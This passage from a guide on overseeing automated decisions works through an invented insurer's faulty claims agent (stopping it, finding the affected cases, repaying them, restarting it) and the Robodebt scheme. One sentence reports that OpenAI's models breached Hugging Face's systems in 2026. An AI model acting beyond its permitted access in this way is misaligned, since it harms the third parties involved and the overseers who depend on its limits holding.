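The idea is sensible but untested. Herrmann derived the six levels from a theory of how people plan their actions, and acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete system of this kind. Laboratory tests would be difficult, because people intervene in rare situations that researchers can't easily predict or reproduce.

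### Choosing how much to stop

Suppose the insurer has just discovered the handwriting fault from the earlier example, where the agent underpays 8 of the 80 handwritten claims it settles each day. It could stop the agent completely, stop it for handwritten claims only, or let it continue while people review its work. Assume that settling a claim by hand takes 15 minutes, a review takes 6, staff cost £40 an hour and reviewers catch 60% of errors:

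| Response | Staff time a day | Cost a day | People the agent still underpays each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything and settle 1,600 claims by hand | 400 hours | £16,000 | 0 |
| Stop handwritten claims only and settle 80 by hand | 20 hours | £800 | 0 |
| Keep running and review all 1,600 claims | 160 hours | £6,400 | About 3 |
| Keep running and review the 80 handwritten claims | 8 hours | £320 | About 3 |

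The partial stop is the best choice here. It costs more than the £480 that the agent underpays each day, but the underpaid money belongs to the policyholders. A full stop would need 400 hours, but the insurer has only 75, so most households would wait. Gaube and colleagues say that oversight should also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces. A queue of 6,500 households is one of those risks.

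A partial stop works only if the insurer knows which claims are affected. If payments are going wrong and nobody can tell why, the insurer may have to stop everything, especially if it can't recover the money or reverse the harm.

Reviewing every case is a safe compromise only if reviewers can see the fault. They might notice a misread receipt if they looked at the photograph, but they would probably miss the 5% underpayment of water damage claims, however many they read.

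### Deciding before the facts are clear

Several people at the insurer can already pause the agent. Because a warning rarely comes with proof, the insurer also needs a rule for how long a pause should last while the facts are uncertain.

A rough calculation can help. In the earlier water damage example, the fault cost policyholders £9,600 a day and a pause cost the insurer £3,000 a day. If the owner isn't sure that the fault exists, a pause is worthwhile when

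chance that the fault is real × £9,600 > £3,000

The threshold is 3,000 ÷ 9,600, or about 31%. The owner can't estimate the chance precisely, but many managers would wait for much more certainty than one in three. The threshold should be lower if the harm is irreversible, and can be higher if the insurer can repay everyone quickly.

The insurer also has to decide what happens if nobody makes a decision. For instance, the owner might have until the end of the next working day to lift a pause, with written reasons. If the owner does nothing, the pause continues. A warning that the system may be unlawful should go to someone outside the owner's department, and the owner shouldn't be able to dismiss it alone.

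### Robodebt: years of warnings

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. Its software applied a fixed calculation, so it was rule-based automation, not AI. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method, known as income averaging. The software spread a person's yearly pay from tax records evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the government asked the person for evidence, and demanded repayment from anyone who couldn't show that their report was right.

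Suppose a student earned A$7,800 over the summer and nothing during term, and reported this correctly. Averaging that over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$300 each, so the student would seem to have hidden A$300 in every fortnight of term. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation that averaging assumed stable earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people would have needed years-old payslips to defend themselves.

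The first serious warning came before the scheme started. In November 2014, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the legal magazine LSJ. There is no evidence that, at the time, the advice reached the Department of Human Services, which was building the scheme. But the Royal Commission into Robodebt found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew by March 2015 that Social Services considered averaging unlawful. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme that month, based on a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

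By the end of 2016, the public was criticising the scheme's accuracy and legality. Human Services paused it in January 2017 to improve how it worked for recipients. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was also examining the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law, and it resumed. The government could have used the pause to settle the legal question, but it settled only some practical ones.

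More objections followed. Mark Gladman, a lawyer at Human Services, told the inquiry that he had raised concerns in 2017, and InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that nobody acted on officials' doubts about legality. An appeals tribunal rejected averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In May 2018, Human Services referred one such decision to Social Services, which sought outside legal advice, Lawyers Weekly reports. The scheme was still running in September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the method broke social security law. In November, five years after the first legal advice, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averages.

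By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government had wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and that a 2020 legal settlement came to A$1.2 billion. The government cancelled the remaining debts based on averaging and said it would refund what it had wrongly collected. Money could repair only some of the harm, and the inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

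The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". It lasted so long partly because the two departments failed to share legal advice and because, as in Michigan, the method stayed in use after people appealed successfully. But better communication alone might not have been enough, because some officials knew of the legal problem and concealed it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several would suit other organisations that automate decisions:

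- Finalise draft legal advice within three months, or record why not.
- Bring important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention.
- Give front-line staff a way to report problems, and have managers respond.
- Generally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it.
- Publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them.

The invented insurer could apply the second by sending every successful appeal to the independent checker, who would ask whether the same reasoning applied to other claims.

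### Finding everyone affected

Once the insurer has stopped a fault, it needs to do a look-back, which is a search through past decisions for everyone affected. Suppose it knows that the handwriting fault began sometime in the last 60 working days. The agent settled 80 handwritten claims a day, so a full look-back would cover 4,800 claims.

The insurer can find the starting date with far fewer. It checks 44 handwritten claims from the middle day. If any are misread, the fault had already begun, so the insurer searches the earlier half. If none are, it searches the later half. It keeps halving the range until one day remains:

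| Step | Day tested | Any misread receipts? | Possible starting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Yes | 1 to 30 |
| 2 | 15 | No | 16 to 30 |
| 3 | 23 | Yes | 16 to 23 |
| 4 | 19 | No | 20 to 23 |
| 5 | 21 | No | 22 to 23 |
| 6 | 22 | No | 23 |

Checking 44 claims at each of six steps means checking 264 claims, which takes about 13 hours at 3 minutes each. Checking all 4,800 would take 240 hours. The insurer uses 44 because the fault affects 10% of handwritten claims, so the chance of finding at least one error among 44 is 1 − 0.9⁴⁴, or about 99%.

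The insurer then checks all 3,040 handwritten claims from the 38 days starting on day 23 and corrects those the agent got wrong. About 304 will be underpaid, and at £60 each the insurer owes about £18,240. The search saves only about a third of the checking in this example, and it would save nothing if the fault had begun on day 1. But the insurer learns within a day or two when the fault began, and can compare that date with the record of changes. If the supplier updated the model on day 23, the update is the likely cause.

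This method assumes that the fault began once and then persisted. It could give a badly wrong date for an intermittent fault, such as one Anthropic had in 2025. If the insurer suspects an intermittent fault, it could instead check 44 claims from each of the 12 weeks, 528 in all, to see whether the fault stopped and returned.

Even with a persistent fault, each test has about a 1% chance of missing it. A miss makes the estimated starting date too late, which leaves out people who are owed money. If all six tests fell on days when the fault was present, the chance of all six being right would be about 94%. The insurer should therefore check another 44 claims from the week before the date it finds. If that date is day 1, it should check 44 claims from the days just before the 60-day period.

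### Telling people and correcting their cases

The insurer should pay the 304 policyholders without making them apply, because many won't know that £60 is missing. The letter should explain in plain language what went wrong, how the insurer calculated the payment and how to dispute it. The Royal Commission's recommendations for Australia's benefits agency are also useful here. They call for telephone and face-to-face contact as well as online services, and for language that doesn't make people feel ashamed.

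Some people need to be told about the problem before the look-back is complete. If the agent has wrongly refused drying equipment, the insurer should immediately warn everyone who was refused it, because some could still dry out their homes before mould appears. The insurer can work out afterwards which refusals were wrong. For a missing £60, the insurer can reasonably take an extra week and send one accurate letter.

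Correcting the payment may not correct everything that depended on it. The insurer's actuaries need the new figures before they set next year's premiums, and any policyholder whose complaint the insurer rejected deserves an apology. If the fault also caused overpayments, the insurer should think carefully before demanding the money back from people who did nothing wrong.

### Reporting a serious incident in the EU

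Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to report serious incidents to the national authorities. These include incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights.

A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* also sets final deadlines, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

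| Type of incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Every organisation should follow a similar rule and save a copy of the faulty system before repairing it, because a hurried repair can destroy evidence of the cause.

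The reporting deadlines do not make providers detect faults sooner, because a provider that learns of a fault after two years can still report it on time.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amending text from the Council of the European Union (2026) left that date unchanged. But the text postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the rules on oversight until December 2027 or August 2028, so few providers will probably have to report under Article 73 before then. When one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, some reports will go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

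The European Commission consulted on draft guidance in September 2025 but had not published a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* described the 2026 changes. The Act's scope is also in doubt. OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' breach of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made this incident reportable but that some future incidents may fall outside it.

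Even if its agent falls outside the high-risk rules, the invented insurer would have to consider what to tell its own regulator. It could also use the Act's deadlines as a model for reporting faults to its board.

### Conditions for restarting

A repair should address what set off the error, what spread it (Wu's amplifier) and what hid it (Wu's concealer). Before the agent handles handwritten receipts again, the insurer should therefore have a check that would catch the old fault and have tested it on a copy of the system.

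The partial stop is a good time to test the repair. While staff settle the 80 handwritten claims each day, the repaired agent can propose a payment for each without making it, and software can compare its proposals with the staff's payments. If the agent still misread 10% of receipts, it would have only about a 1% chance of reading 44 in a row correctly. To be 95% confident that it misreads fewer than 1%, the insurer needs about 300 receipts without an error, which takes just under four days.

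The owner and the independent checker can then agree in writing to a restart and a condition for stopping again. For example, people could check all 400 handwritten claims in the first week. The old fault would produce about 40 errors, while an agent that misread 1% of claims would produce about 4. A limit of 10 errors would be very likely to catch the old fault and unlikely to stop an agent that was working properly.

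A restart after a legal or ethical objection needs a different test. If a lawyer says that the agent has no right to refuse a type of claim, 300 accurate refusals don't show that the lawyer is wrong. In 2017, nobody should have restarted Robodebt until someone independent had determined whether averaging was lawful.

### Reviewing the failure without blame

After a failure, the people who know most about it may fear punishment. In a blame-free review, the organisation promises not to punish honest mistakes, to encourage these people to share what they know. Aviation has long used this approach. At the invented insurer, a reviewer might admit that they had stopped opening photographs in the afternoons because the queue was too long. The insurer could then shorten the queue, but it might never hear about the problem if the reviewer could lose their job for admitting it.

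The main objection is that such a review can shield people who deserve to be held accountable. If everyone agrees that "the system" failed, managers who ignored warnings may keep their jobs, and victims may reasonably feel that nobody has taken responsibility.

Robodebt shows how hard it can be to get both full disclosure and punishment. The National Anti-Corruption Commission publicly found that two officials, Withnell and Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four people it investigated had not. It didn't refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal courts can't use key admissions made during the investigation.

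An organisation can reduce this conflict by holding two separate inquiries. The first examines what happened and how to prevent it from happening again, and protects people who report their own honest mistakes. The second deals with anyone suspected of lying, hiding evidence or punishing a colleague who raised a concern, and gathers its own evidence. The organisation has to publish this distinction before anything goes wrong, or employees will suspect that managers are inventing it to suit themselves.

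An owner who is protected from punishment should still have to explain the failure. The reviewer who stopped opening photographs should be safe from punishment after admitting it. The claims manager who knew about the queue should have to explain to the board why it stayed that long. If the manager hid complaints to protect a savings target, the second inquiry should deal with that.
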